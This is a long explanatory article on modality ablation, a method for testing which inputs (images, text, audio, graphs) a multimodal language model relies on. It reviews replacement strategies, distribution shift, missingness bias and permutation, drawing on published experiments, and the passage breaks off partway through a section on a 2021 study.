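# Modality ablation as a measure of which inputs a multimodal model depends on

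## What modality ablation is and what it can show

Modality ablation tests which inputs a multimodal language model depends on. Such a model writes text, as a chatbot does, but accepts other kinds of input besides text. Each kind of input is a modality, which can be text, an image, audio, a series of numbers, or a graph (a set of items and the links between them). The tester removes or alters one modality, leaves the others alone, and compares the model's outputs with its outputs on the full input. The change serves as a measure of reliance, which is how much the model's outputs depend on that modality for the data tested.

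Modality ablation is useful because a good score does not show which inputs a model's answers depend on. Developers have built models that write radiology reports from scans, as in *A Unified Vision-Language Model for PSMA PET/CT Report Generation* (2026), and models that reason about medical sensor recordings, as in *OpenTSLM* (2025). A model given a scan may read it or may produce a plausible answer from the wording of the request, and finding out which requires removing the scan. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that models often kept high accuracy in medical stress tests after the visual input was removed, and four leading models in *MIRAGE* (2026) kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without any images.

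### How images, numbers and graphs reach a language model

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Any other kind of input has to enter the same sequence, either as vectors from an encoder or as text.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image reaches a language model through an encoder. The vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images, converts the image into a sequence of vectors. A smaller network, the projector, maps these into the space of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the resulting vectors, known as visual tokens, together with the tokens of the question. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design as typical of current models. In Google's Gemma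 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches, and passes 256 visual tokens to the language model. Sensor recordings and graphs can enter a model the same way, through their own encoders.

The other method is to write the input as text. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) turns the series 1.0, 20, 0.33 into the string "1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3", with spaces so the model's tokenizer does not break up the digits unpredictably. It also draws each series as a picture and tries the digits and picture together. A graph can be written as a list of numbered items with their attributes, followed by a list of links, each with a source, a relation and a destination. *NAG* (2026) includes such a template.

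A model can receive the same content both as an encoded recording and as text, which complicates any ablation. *OpenTSLM* interleaves encoded recordings with written descriptions. Deleting a recording while keeping its description removes one channel but may remove little of the information, so "we removed the time series" is an incomplete account of the experiment.

### A drop from 80% to 60%

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions about photographs and gets 800 right. The tester then removes the photographs, or replaces each one with a blank, an average image, an image from another question or a corrupted version, and the model gets 600 right. Random guessing would get about 250 right, so the chance level, the accuracy reached without using any of the input, is 25%.

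Replacing the photographs in this way lowers the model's accuracy on these questions by 20 points. Without them, it still scores 35 points above chance using the text. If we crudely assume that the model either gets a question right from the text or picks uniformly at random among the four options, then about 467 of its 600 correct answers came from the text and the other 133 from chance.

The net loss of 200 could be 200 answers going from right to wrong, or 300 going from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. The model may well also use the photograph, when it has one, on the 600 questions it can answer without it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can observe directly from an output whether the model used an image that was present, so the paper reasonably infers this by comparing the answers with and without the image.

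The cause of the loss is uncertain too, because replacing an input can create distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model received in training and those it receives in the test. A model that always had a photograph in training may perform worse with a grey square simply because the square is unfamiliar. The 20 points would then overstate what the photographs contributed.

Redundancy can produce the opposite error. Redundancy is information about the answer that either of two modalities supplies alone. For example, drivers can recognize a stop sign by its word or by its unique shape, so they still stop if the word is painted over or the shape is changed. Similarly, when two modalities are redundant, removing one may not change the model's performance even though the model uses it every time.

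Synergy is information about the answer that appears only in the combination of modalities. For example, if a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and another at the top, you need to know the positions of both to tell whether the lamp is on, and either one alone tells you nothing. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) argues that an accuracy drop fails to distinguish a modality that is informative by itself from one that is valuable only through its interaction with another. This is true of a single drop, since removing the photographs could lower accuracy by 20 points in either case.

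### Changing the input or retraining the model

Two quite different experiments could have produced the 60% in the example.

A test-time ablation changes a trained model's inputs but not its weights. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) introduces a measure based on this method. For each question in the test set, it replaces the input from one modality with a real input of the same modality from another example, a procedure known as permutation. It then compares accuracy with and without the replacement.

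In a retrained ablation, the tester trains a new model without the modality and compares it with the original. The new model can learn during training to make fuller use of the remaining inputs, but it may use them differently from the original model.

Different ways of ablating the same input can give very different results. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied G-Retriever, a system that answers questions about graphs and receives each graph both as a single encoded token and as a written list of items and links. Setting the encoded token to zero at test time made it seem indispensable, lowering scores by between 60 and 82 points on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Replacing it with the token from another example lowered scores by at most 1.3 points. The researchers also trained a version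 with a constant vector in place of the token, which carries no information about the graph. That version scored 85.56, 81.40 and 71.25 on the three benchmarks, compared with 85.56, 81.35 and 70.33 for the original.

What the trained model depends on, then, is the presence of a token with roughly the usual value. The graph that went into the token hardly matters to the answers. Zeroing the token created an input unlike anything in training, and the test-time result on its own would have misled anyone who took it for a measure of graph reading. (The written copy of the graph is another matter. Removing that cost 19 to 51 points.)

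Retraining also has weaknesses. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) call comparisons between models an opaque tool because the differences are often small and can come from the random seed, the search for good training settings or the number of models tried. An outsider who can only send questions to a commercial model cannot retrain it at all, so test-time ablation is usually the only option.

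### The early history in visual question answering

The problem became apparent in visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) described a neural network that answered 19.43% of questions about indoor scenes correctly. A version trained without the pictures got 17.15% right, while people who guessed without the pictures got less than 8%.

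*VQA* (2015) introduced a much larger dataset the same year, with more than 600,000 questions about photographs. Its best model scored 57.75% on open-ended questions, and the corresponding question-only model scored 50.39%. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66%. People scored 83.30% with the picture and 40.81% without it. The question-only model outscored people who couldn't see the picture, but unlike them it had been trained on many examples of the answers common in this dataset.

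*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) measured those tendencies. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%. Part of the reason is that people wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they rarely asked about objects that weren't there, such as a clock tower in a picture without one.

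These question-only models were retrained ablations, but researchers mostly treated them as baselines and only gradually came to see them as tests. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) complained that many papers ablated only language or only vision, and asked for both. Hessel and Lee, and later Gat and colleagues, designed tests for a single trained model. Gat and colleagues found that newer, more accurate visual question answering models tended to rely less on the image than their predecessors, a trend that accuracy scores alone could not have shown.

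### Four claims and the comparison each one needs

Authors often report one accuracy drop and then draw on it for several conclusions of very different strength. It helps to keep them apart.

| Claim | Comparison it requires |
|---|---|
| This model's answers change with the input | One trained model: its answers on the real input against its answers on a replacement, question by question |
| This model needs the input to be accurate | The same trained model: accuracy on the real input against accuracy on a replacement that takes away the information and disturbs as little else as possible |
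| This benchmark cannot be solved without the input | The strongest models anyone can train or find for the remaining inputs, against the chance level |
| No model could do the task without the input | An argument from the way the data arise that the remaining inputs leave the answer open |

A test of whether a model's answers change with the input should count the changed answers, because accuracy can hide them. If 150 answers go from right to wrong and another 150 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 300 answers have changed. The comparison should also include a rerun on identical inputs, because some answers may change even when the input doesn't. Di Francesco and colleagues evaluated the same weights twice on one benchmark without altering anything, and the scores differed by 1.04 points.

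Most test-time ablations test whether a model needs an input to be accurate. The result depends on what replaces the input, as the zeroed graph token shows. It also applies only to the model as trained: G-Retriever's accuracy collapses without its graph token, but a retrained version performs adequately with a constant in its place.

Testing whether a benchmark requires a particular input calls for models retrained without it, or at least capable models that can work from the remaining inputs. A single text-only model with a high score is enough to refute the claim that a benchmark requires images, but if a text-only model fails, a better one might still succeed. Thomason and colleagues tested two sets of questions about simulated rooms. The language-only model scored 41.7% on a set with randomised scenes, the same as giving the most common answers, while the full model scored 88.3%. The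 designers of the other set had filtered out easy questions, but the language-only model still scored 48.8%, compared with 19.8% for the most common answer and 64.0% for the full model.

Their navigation results show that the outcome of an ablation can depend on how the models were trained. The task was to follow written directions through houses that were not in the training data. When training kept the model on the correct route at every step, the version without vision succeeded more often than the full model, 22.1% to 19.6%. When training let the model act on its own choices and then corrected it, the full model did better on the same houses and directions, 21.8% to 13.9%. A researcher who had only the first pair of numbers might have concluded that vision was useless for this benchmark.

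Averages across datasets can also mislead. Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, trained language models to classify items in six graphs, such as papers in a citation network. Accuracy averaged 69.48% with a template that encoded the links and 75.29% with only the item's own text. These benchmarks are therefore largely solvable without the links, but nearly all of the text-only advantage comes from two of the six datasets, and on two others the template with links did better by about 2.6 points.

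Experiments cannot establish that no model could do the task without the input, because that claim covers every possible model, including those nobody has built. Establishing it requires an argument about the data. Hessel and Lee created an artificial task for which such an argument exists. They drew two random vectors, presented one as "text" and the other as "image", and labeled the pair by whether their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) was positive or negative. A model given only one of the vectors can do no better than chance. A neural network given both reached 99.0% accuracy.

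Goyal and colleagues tried something similar with real photographs. For each question, they asked people to find a second, similar picture with a different answer. A model that uses only the question gives the same answer for both pictures, so it must get at least one wrong. But for 22% of the questions, people could find no suitable second picture among the 24 candidates, and in about 9% of cases the new picture had the same answer as the original. A question-only model trained on the new data still scored 43.01%, against 24.04% for always giving the most common answer. This score is weaker evidence against the method than it may seem, because a question-only model can still get one picture in each pair right by guessing well.

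A benchmark can also require the image little or not at all, even when the task it represents does require it. Nobody can tell what colour an unknown car is without seeing it, but if most of the cars in a dataset are white, a model that always answers "white" will score well. Early visual question answering benchmarks had roughly this problem, so a high question-only score on them was evidence about the questions people had collected and did not show that questions about pictures can be answered without the pictures.

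## Choosing what to put in place of the removed input

A tester who removes an image has to decide what the model gets instead. Suppose the original input is a photograph of a dog in a kitchen, with the question "Is there a dog in the picture?" The tester could send the question alone or with a black rectangle, a blurred copy of the photograph, or a photograph of a beach. The question alone gives the model no evidence about whether there was a dog. The blurred copy may still show the dog. The black rectangle and the beach contain no dog, so a model that reads them correctly will answer "no", which is the wrong answer for the original photograph.

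### Deleting the input

When the tester deletes the photograph, the model receives only the text of the prompt. This removes all the information in the photograph, its size and any sign that it existed, without adding anything false. However, the prompt may still mention "the picture", and models can respond differently if they are told that it is missing. Some software also inserts a placeholder for a missing image, so it helps to check what the model actually receives.

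A tester with access to a model's internals can delete some of the visual tokens. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking*, using POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. Deleting 75% of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3%. But the researchers point out that the encoder mixes information between patches before the tokens reach the language model. The remaining quarter may therefore contain much of the information that was in the deleted tokens.

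### A blank image

A black, grey or white image goes through the encoder just as a photograph would, so the model still gets visual tokens. The replacement removes the objects, colours and layout of the original but preserves the presence of an image, and its size if the tester matches the dimensions. It can also add false information, which is easy to overlook. If the original showed a dog, for example, the blank image is good evidence that there is no dog.

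How much this matters depends on how many of the right answers are "yes". If "yes" is right for 80% of the questions, a model that gets no image and always guesses "yes" scores 80%, while a model that gets a black image and answers "no" each time, because the image contains none of the objects asked about, scores 20%. Their scores differ by 60 points even though neither model has any information about the original photographs. If half the right answers were "yes", both would score 50%.

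The colour of this baseline image matters too. Black suggests an answer to "Was this photograph taken at night?", and air appears black on a chest X-ray. Many encoders subtract an average colour from every pixel before processing an image, so mid-grey pixels become values close to zero and black pixels become strongly negative. Grey is therefore more neutral numerically, but it is still a picture of something grey, and no colour is neutral for every question. A practical check is to run the ablation with two different colours. If the scores differ, the blank image itself is affecting the answers.

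### An average feature vector

The tester can also do the averaging after the encoder. For each position *i* in the sequence of visual tokens, take the vectors that *N* different images produce there and average them:

average vector at *i* = (vector at *i* for image 1 + … + vector at *i* for image *N*) / *N*

The model then gets the same set of averages with every question. This removes everything specific to one image but keeps the number of tokens and whatever the images have in common, for example that they are all chest X-rays. The averages add less false information than a blank image, which depicts an empty scene.

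An average vector may not resemble any of the vectors that went into it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a length of about 0.71. Averaging the vectors for thousands of varied images can produce a much shorter vector, and the model may never have received anything like it. A tester can scale the average back up to a typical length, but this corrects only the length.

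A vector of zeros is cruder than an average vector and can be much worse, as it was for G-Retriever's graph token. Inserting either vector requires access to the model's internals. With a commercial model, the tester can only average the pixels of many images and send the result as a picture.

### Noise, blur and masks

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so small print and fine texture disappear first, while colours and layout survive. Noise changes pixels at random and adds a false texture. A mask covers part of the image completely and leaves the rest unchanged.

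Lan and colleagues tried several of these on seven open models. They covered 50% or 75% of the image area with black, and in another condition they mixed the image with random noise. They call this second condition "blur", but the formula is

new image = (1 − α) × original + α × noise

with α set to 0.5 or 0.75. Besides POPE they used A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that call for general knowledge, and MME, a broad set of yes/no questions about images. The seven models' average accuracy was:

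| Benchmark | Full image | 75% covered in black | Noise, α = 0.75 | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96% | 78% | 67% | 51% |
| A-OKVQA | 85% | 68% | 68% | 46% |
| MME | 85% | 73% | 76% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that accuracy falls to near chance without an image but changes little when the image is severely damaged. The drop to near chance holds for POPE and MME, where guessing scores about 50%. But A-OKVQA questions have four options, so the 46% accuracy without an image is well above the 25% expected from guessing, and some of the correct answers must come from the text.

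The other half depends on what counts as severe. Covering 75% of the pixels need not remove 75% of the evidence, since someone who sees a quarter of a kitchen can often tell that it contains a refrigerator. Mixing in noise at α = 0.75 leaves a faint copy of the whole picture, yet on POPE it removed almost two thirds of the advantage that the images gave. The results are good evidence that coarse visual information is enough for many of these questions, but weaker evidence that the models make little use of images.

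Noise can also change whether a model attempts an answer. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option to the yes/no questions, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of the heavily noisy images and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%. Neither model chose it when there was no image. The other five models rarely chose it under any condition. A tester who counts "unknown" as a wrong answer would conclude from the first two models' results that noise removes more information than deletion, which is impossible.

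Masks can target a single object. Lan and colleagues used only POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object each question asked about. On average, the models answered "yes" 96% of the time with the original images, 82% when the mask followed the object's outline, and 62% when it covered a rectangle around the object. Part of the gap between the two masks is probably due to the outline, which still shows the object's shape. A rectangle hides the shape but also removes some of the surroundings.

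In a further test, they used an image generator to replace the object with a different one, which makes "no" the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. If the generator really did remove the original object, these answers are more clearly wrong than a "yes" about a masked object, because nothing is hidden.

### A mismatched input

A real image from another question has almost everything the original had except the connection to the question, including the usual size and, if it comes from the same test set, the usual style and subject matter. This makes permutation attractive, and the perceptual score of Gat and colleagues uses it. But the replacement also shows a complete scene that may point to a wrong answer.

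The model described earlier answered 80% of four-option questions correctly with photographs and 60% without them. If it relies on whatever photograph it gets, even against clues in the text, wrong photographs could lower its accuracy to about 25%, the chance level. The 35-point difference between missing and wrong photographs would come from wrong photographs overriding answers the model could get from the text, so it wouldn't measure information that the right photographs supplied.

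*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on words such as "mine" and "yours", whose meaning depends on who is speaking. In the possessives task, an image shows a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table, with objects near each of them and a green square around one object. The model plays one of the children and chooses between "I prefer mine", "I prefer yours", "You prefer mine" and "You prefer yours", so random guessing would score 25%.

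The prompt names the speaker, the object's owner and the child looking at the object, whose gaze shows a preference for it. If the boy is speaking and the girl is looking at something of his, the answer is "You prefer mine". A model can work this out without the image.

With the full input, Llama-4-Scout scored 85.7%, the best of the seven models, so GPT-4o scored no more than that. (GPT-4o reached 82.6% with another version of the prompt.) In an appendix, Dong and colleagues report what happened with no image, an empty image and an unrelated one:

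| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 34.4% | 27.3% | 21.1% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |

A tester who only deleted the image would conclude that Llama-4-Scout depends on it far more than GPT-4o does, but would conclude the opposite after only replacing it with unrelated images.

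Each score appears to be based on 128 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Llama-4-Scout's rise from 39.1% to 48.4% could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's fall from 70.3% to 26.6% is too large for chance to explain.

GPT-4o does much worse with an unrelated image than with no image, possibly because the unrelated image contradicts the prompt, which describes a boy, a girl and an object in a green square. Without an image, the model can work from that description. With an unrelated image, it may answer from the wrong scene, pick a sentence arbitrarily or decline to pick one. GPT-4o's 26.6% is about what arbitrary picks would score. Dong and colleagues do not specify what the unrelated images showed, which matters because a picture from another question in the same task would still show two children and a table, but perhaps with the green square around the wrong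 child's object.

Missing information alone doesn't explain the scores of 0%, because a model that only lacked information would score around 25%. A score of 0% means that the model was consistently wrong or that its output matched none of the options. Ovis2-8B scored 48.4% with no image and 0% with an empty one, but that result doesn't measure how much it relies on images. Reading a few dozen of the raw answers would probably show which explanation is correct.

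Dong and colleagues conclude that the losses confirm that visual information contributes meaningfully to performance. This seems too strong, because the prompt already contains everything the answer requires. Their main experiment, which used a gentler replacement, also counts against it. They drew green squares around all the objects, so that the image no longer showed which one the prompt meant but the scene stayed intact. Accuracy hardly changed, and for some models it rose slightly. The models do worse when the scene in the prompt is missing or wrong, but they seem to make little use of the mark that identifies the object.

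### Graded corruption

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, argue that deleting an input changes the task and mixes up reliance with distribution shift. They prefer to damage the input and leave it in place. Their test has 273 questions, each with text, audio, and either video or a still image. They damaged one modality at a time in 14 ways, such as dropping words, adding visual noise or muting part of a recording, at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. They tested 14 models, keeping each question's answer options and correct answer fixed.

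A damaged input is still present and keeps much of its style and some of its content. How much content survives depends on the kind of damage as well as the severity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.95% on intact inputs and 72.01% with no visual input. At severity 70, it scored 80.97% with low resolution and 67.79% with visual noise, so the noise lowered its score more than removing the visual input did. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, by contrast, scored higher with the noise (70.37%) than with no visual input (58.11%).

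Kang and colleagues subtract accuracy with a modality damaged from accuracy with it missing, so a positive difference means that the damaged input did more harm than no input. Averaged over the 14 models, the difference is −4.27 points for text, +1.93 for vision and +2.69 for audio. On average, then, damaged text was better than no text, while damaged vision or audio input was worse than none.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that damaged text still helps the model, while damaged images and sound are worse than no input from those modalities. Damaged input can do harm for the same reason a mismatched image can. It may point to a wrong answer or make the model rely less on the modalities that are still intact.

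However, the value for vision, +1.93, does not match the accuracies in the same paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.98% with no visual input and 73.57% with noise at severity 70, the most harmful of the seven kinds of visual damage for that model. The difference is −2.59 points, but the paper lists +1.18. Nine of the 14 models scored lower with no visual input than with their most harmful visual damage. Kang and colleagues may have compared a different selection of runs, but the +1.93 is not safe to rely on until that is clear.

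The sign of the audio result also depends on whether removal is compared with the most harmful damage or with typical damage. Twelve of the models did better with no audio than with their most harmful audio damage at severity 70, which agrees with the positive sign. But removing the audio lowered scores by 5.7 points on average, compared with 5.1 for the three kinds of audio damage, which would make the sign negative. Only the text result is secure, since removing the text lowered scores by 16.4 points, about twice the average drop from damaging it at severity 70.

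The set of questions can also differ between conditions. Annotators discarded damaged images and recordings they could no longer interpret, which at severity 70 removed 83% of the partly covered images and 56% of the muted recordings. The remaining cases are probably easier, so Kang and colleagues treat the performance losses from these kinds of damage as underestimates. A comparison of damaged and absent inputs should use the same questions for both.

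Graded corruption has an advantage over the other replacements because people can take the same test, which gives some idea of how much information survived. On questions where the original answer was still defensible, the worst visual damage lowered the models' scores by 10.97 points and people's by 2.20. Most of what people needed was therefore still there, and the models were worse at using it. This is a finding about robustness rather than reliance, since a model can depend heavily on video and still cope well with damaged frames.

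### Matching the replacement to the claim

| Claim | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| This model's answers change with the image | A mismatched image from the same test set | The change does not show how much the right image helped |
| This model needs the image to be accurate | No image, plus a grey image or average feature vector | The model may react to the gap or the blank itself |
| This benchmark cannot be solved without images | No image, with the strongest available models | A better text-only model may still succeed |
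| This model needs fine visual detail | Blur or low resolution at several severities | The severity number does not measure lost information |
| This model copes with poor inputs | Realistic damage, with people taking the same test | Discarding unreadable cases makes the test easier |
| This model relies on a particular object | A rectangular mask, plus a swapped object | The surroundings may give the answer away |

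No replacement is reliable enough to use alone, so a tester should run at least two, keeping the questions and the rest of the prompt the same. Deletion and a mismatched image make a good pair because deletion withholds evidence, while a mismatched image supplies false evidence. If both lower the score by about the same amount, the result probably doesn't depend on which replacement is used. If the mismatched image lowers it far more, as the unrelated one did for GPT-4o, the model is responding to the image, but the larger drop overstates what the right image contributed. If deletion lowers it far more, the model may depend on having some image present without making much use of its content. The write-up should report the two scores separately, since an average would hide this difference.

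## Telling lost information from unfamiliar input

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 76.68% of images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. New classifiers trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way got 63.53% right, so the remaining pixels still held much of the information needed to classify the images.

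So most of the useful evidence was still in the damaged images, and the original classifier failed to use it because it had not been trained on images like these. In any test-time ablation, a drop in performance can come from distribution shift as well as from lost information.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this does not make the result ambiguous for a single trained model, because the change in its output was caused by the tester replacing part of the input. A model that had seen such replacements in training would be a different model.

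Their own objection is that people who hear that a model relies on certain words assume this reflects what it learned from its training data, when with an unfamiliar input the result also depends on the network's design, the training settings and the random initial weights. Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure how much the word "terrible" matters, a tester replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, and sees how far the model's confidence falls. But the mask token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model never learned how to respond to it. Its more or less arbitrary response then affects the measured importance of every word.

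To see how much unfamiliar input matters, Hase and colleagues trained a second set of models on the usual examples plus copies with 50–95% of the words removed. They then used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence in its answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, confidence fell by an average of 55.78 points for the ordinary models and 31.62 for the models trained with missing words. The 24-point difference is a large share of the ordinary models' apparent reliance on the removed words, though we can't attribute all of it to unfamiliarity because the comparison is between different models.

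### Missingness bias

An unfamiliar input can push a model towards particular wrong answers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches in ImageNet photographs and gave the images to a ResNet-50. With half the patches blacked out, its predictions were concentrated in a few categories such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which scattered black squares somewhat resemble. They call this missingness bias, meaning that the model responds to the mask itself and makes errors that have little to do with what the mask hides.

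The ResNet changed its predictions quickly even when the researchers masked the least relevant patches first. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the old ones. They also masked patches in the order of importance given by four explanations of the model's decisions, one of them random, and the predictions changed at about the same rate for all four. A useful control for any ablation that covers part of an input would therefore be to cover an equally large part that shouldn't matter. If accuracy falls just as far, the test is measuring the effect of the mask.

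For comparison, Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token. A tester can leave out some tokens before the network processes them, which avoids adding black squares to the image. The transformer kept its original answer with large parts of the image missing, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related, such as sea slug for flatworm. Leaving tokens out at this stage removes information more cleanly than removing visual tokens after the encoder, as Lan and colleagues did, because the patches haven't yet exchanged information. However, it requires access to the encoder.

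Vision transformers are not immune if the tester blacks out the patches instead. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe one trained to find tumours in brain scans. Black patches pushed its answers towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model gives each answer on intact and on ablated inputs:

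bias = sum over all answers of *q* × log(*q* / *p*)

where *p* is the answer's share on intact inputs and *q* its share on ablated ones. If a model answers "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on intact scans, but 20% and 80% of the time on ablated scans, the bias is 0.2 × log(0.4) + 0.8 × log(1.6), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the shares don't change, it is zero.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. Before it answers, a classifier gives each possible answer a raw score. MCal multiplies the list of scores *z* by a matrix *W* and adds a vector *b*:

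corrected scores = *Wz* + *b*

It fits *W* and *b* so that the corrected answer on an ablated input matches the model's answer on the intact input as often as possible. The fitting needs no human-labeled answers, and because it is a convex problem, it can't get stuck in a poor solution. The bias depends on how much of the input is missing, so the researchers recommend a separate correction for each fraction removed.

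Sridhar and colleagues tried this on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and a model built from decision trees for tables. MCal consistently reduced the bias and often did better than retraining, though retraining did best on the brain scans. Retraining worked much worse for text, leaving a bias of 0.17 and 0.15 on the two sets of exam questions, compared with less than 0.03 on each of the other six datasets. MCal also improved accuracy on ablated inputs.

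If rescaling the output restores accuracy, the evidence must have got through the network, and the black patches only shifted the final scores. This is a fairly easy way to show that unfamiliarity caused part of a drop. However, the experiments never removed more than 15/16 of an image or 9/10 of a text, and the bias measure breaks down when a whole modality is gone. Suppose that 60% of scans show a tumour and the model gets no scan and no other clue. Its best option is to answer "tumour" every time. Its answers then go from 60/40 to 100/0, which the formula scores as a bias of 0.51 even though the model is answering sensibly. MCal also needs the raw scores, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

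### Pairs that never occur together

Permuting images across examples seems to avoid the problem of unfamiliar input, because the model always gets a real image. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) chose permutation for this reason in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, their study of 23 visual question answering benchmarks. They argue that blank images and empty strings are unnatural inputs with unpredictable effects, while shuffling preserves the distribution of each modality.

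Shuffling one modality across examples preserves the distribution of each modality on its own. If 30% of the photographs show kitchens, 30% still will after the shuffle. But the model receives pairs, and shuffling changes their distribution from p(image, text) to p(image) × p(text), which makes the image independent of the text. For example, the question "What colour is the bus?" can now come with a photograph of a kitchen, a combination the model may never have encountered.

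Statisticians ran into this problem when permuting the columns of a table. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. (This is Giles Hooker; Sara Hooker ran the ImageNet experiment.) Permuting pregnancy status produces records of pregnant men. The measured importance then depends on the model's predictions for these records, and the model has to extrapolate because its training data contains nothing like them.

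They tested this on artificial data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, so the true importance of each was known. Five inputs had a weight of 1; two of these were strongly correlated with each other (0.9), and the other three were independent. Permutation should have ranked all five equally. With a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a small neural network, it ranked the correlated pair higher than the other three, and often above an independent input with a weight of 1.2. With linear regression, the ranking was correct because the true relationship was linear, so the fitted line stayed accurate far from the data. The error occurs when a flexible model is trained on correlated inputs, as multimodal models usually are.

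In a further simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated inputs, but the random forest made the irrelevant one look important. Permuting that input created combinations of values with no nearby training examples, so the forest relied on distant examples with different outcomes, and its predictions changed even though the correct answer had not.

Hooker and Mentch suggest two solutions. One is conditional permutation, which draws the replacement from values that are plausible given the other inputs. The other is to train a new model, either without the input or with a permuted version of it. The subtitle of the later version of their paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), states the drawback, which is that variable importance "requires at least one more model". *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*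 (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also rejects unrestricted permutation and proposes replacements that preserve the dependence between inputs.

For images and text, a rough version of conditional permutation is to pair the question about the bus with a photograph of another bus. The pair is plausible, but the colour may be wrong. This tests less than a full swap does, because both photographs show a bus. It removes only the information that the photograph adds to the question and keeps what the photograph and question share. A model that uses the photograph only to confirm that there is a bus would show no loss.

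It is less clear how far the critique applies to large multimodal models. The simulations used small models and data with ten numeric columns. Some vision-and-language models also train on image–text matching, deciding whether a caption belongs to a picture, so their training includes mismatched pairs, though usually without a question to answer.

An unfamiliar pairing of image and text can easily make a model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly, but it will rarely lead the model to the right answer. High scores after permutation are therefore more trustworthy than large drops. With the wrong images, the three models that Madaan and colleagues combined by majority vote still scored 26 points above random on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and 11.35 points above random on the college-level questions of MMMU. Those points must have come from the text and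 the answer options.

Their conclusion that four other benchmarks require combining image and question is less secure. One of the four is POPE, where half the right answers are "yes". A model that correctly reads a blank image or a random photograph will usually answer "no" and score about 50%, even if it could have guessed many of the answers from the question alone.

### Average feature vectors and a text-only comparison

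Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, replaced images with an average feature vector. They state that this makes the visual input uninformative while keeping it in-distribution, but they didn't test that claim, and it seems doubtful. Their models receive a photograph as 36 vectors, one for each region an object detector picked out, and the ablation makes all 36 the same. Even if the average vector were ordinary by itself, no photograph consists of 36 identical regions. The drop to 0.5% on ImageNet also came from inserting an average, but of pixels, and in only part of each image.

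The study is still one of the most informative modality ablations, because it ablated images and text in turn and included a text-only model for comparison. It covered five models: LXMERT, ViLBERT, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER. All five started from BERT, a text-only model that predicts hidden words, and continued training on the same collection of captioned images. The test data were 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k Entities, each with five captions. People had linked phrases in the captions to regions of the image, which gave 14,433 test cases.

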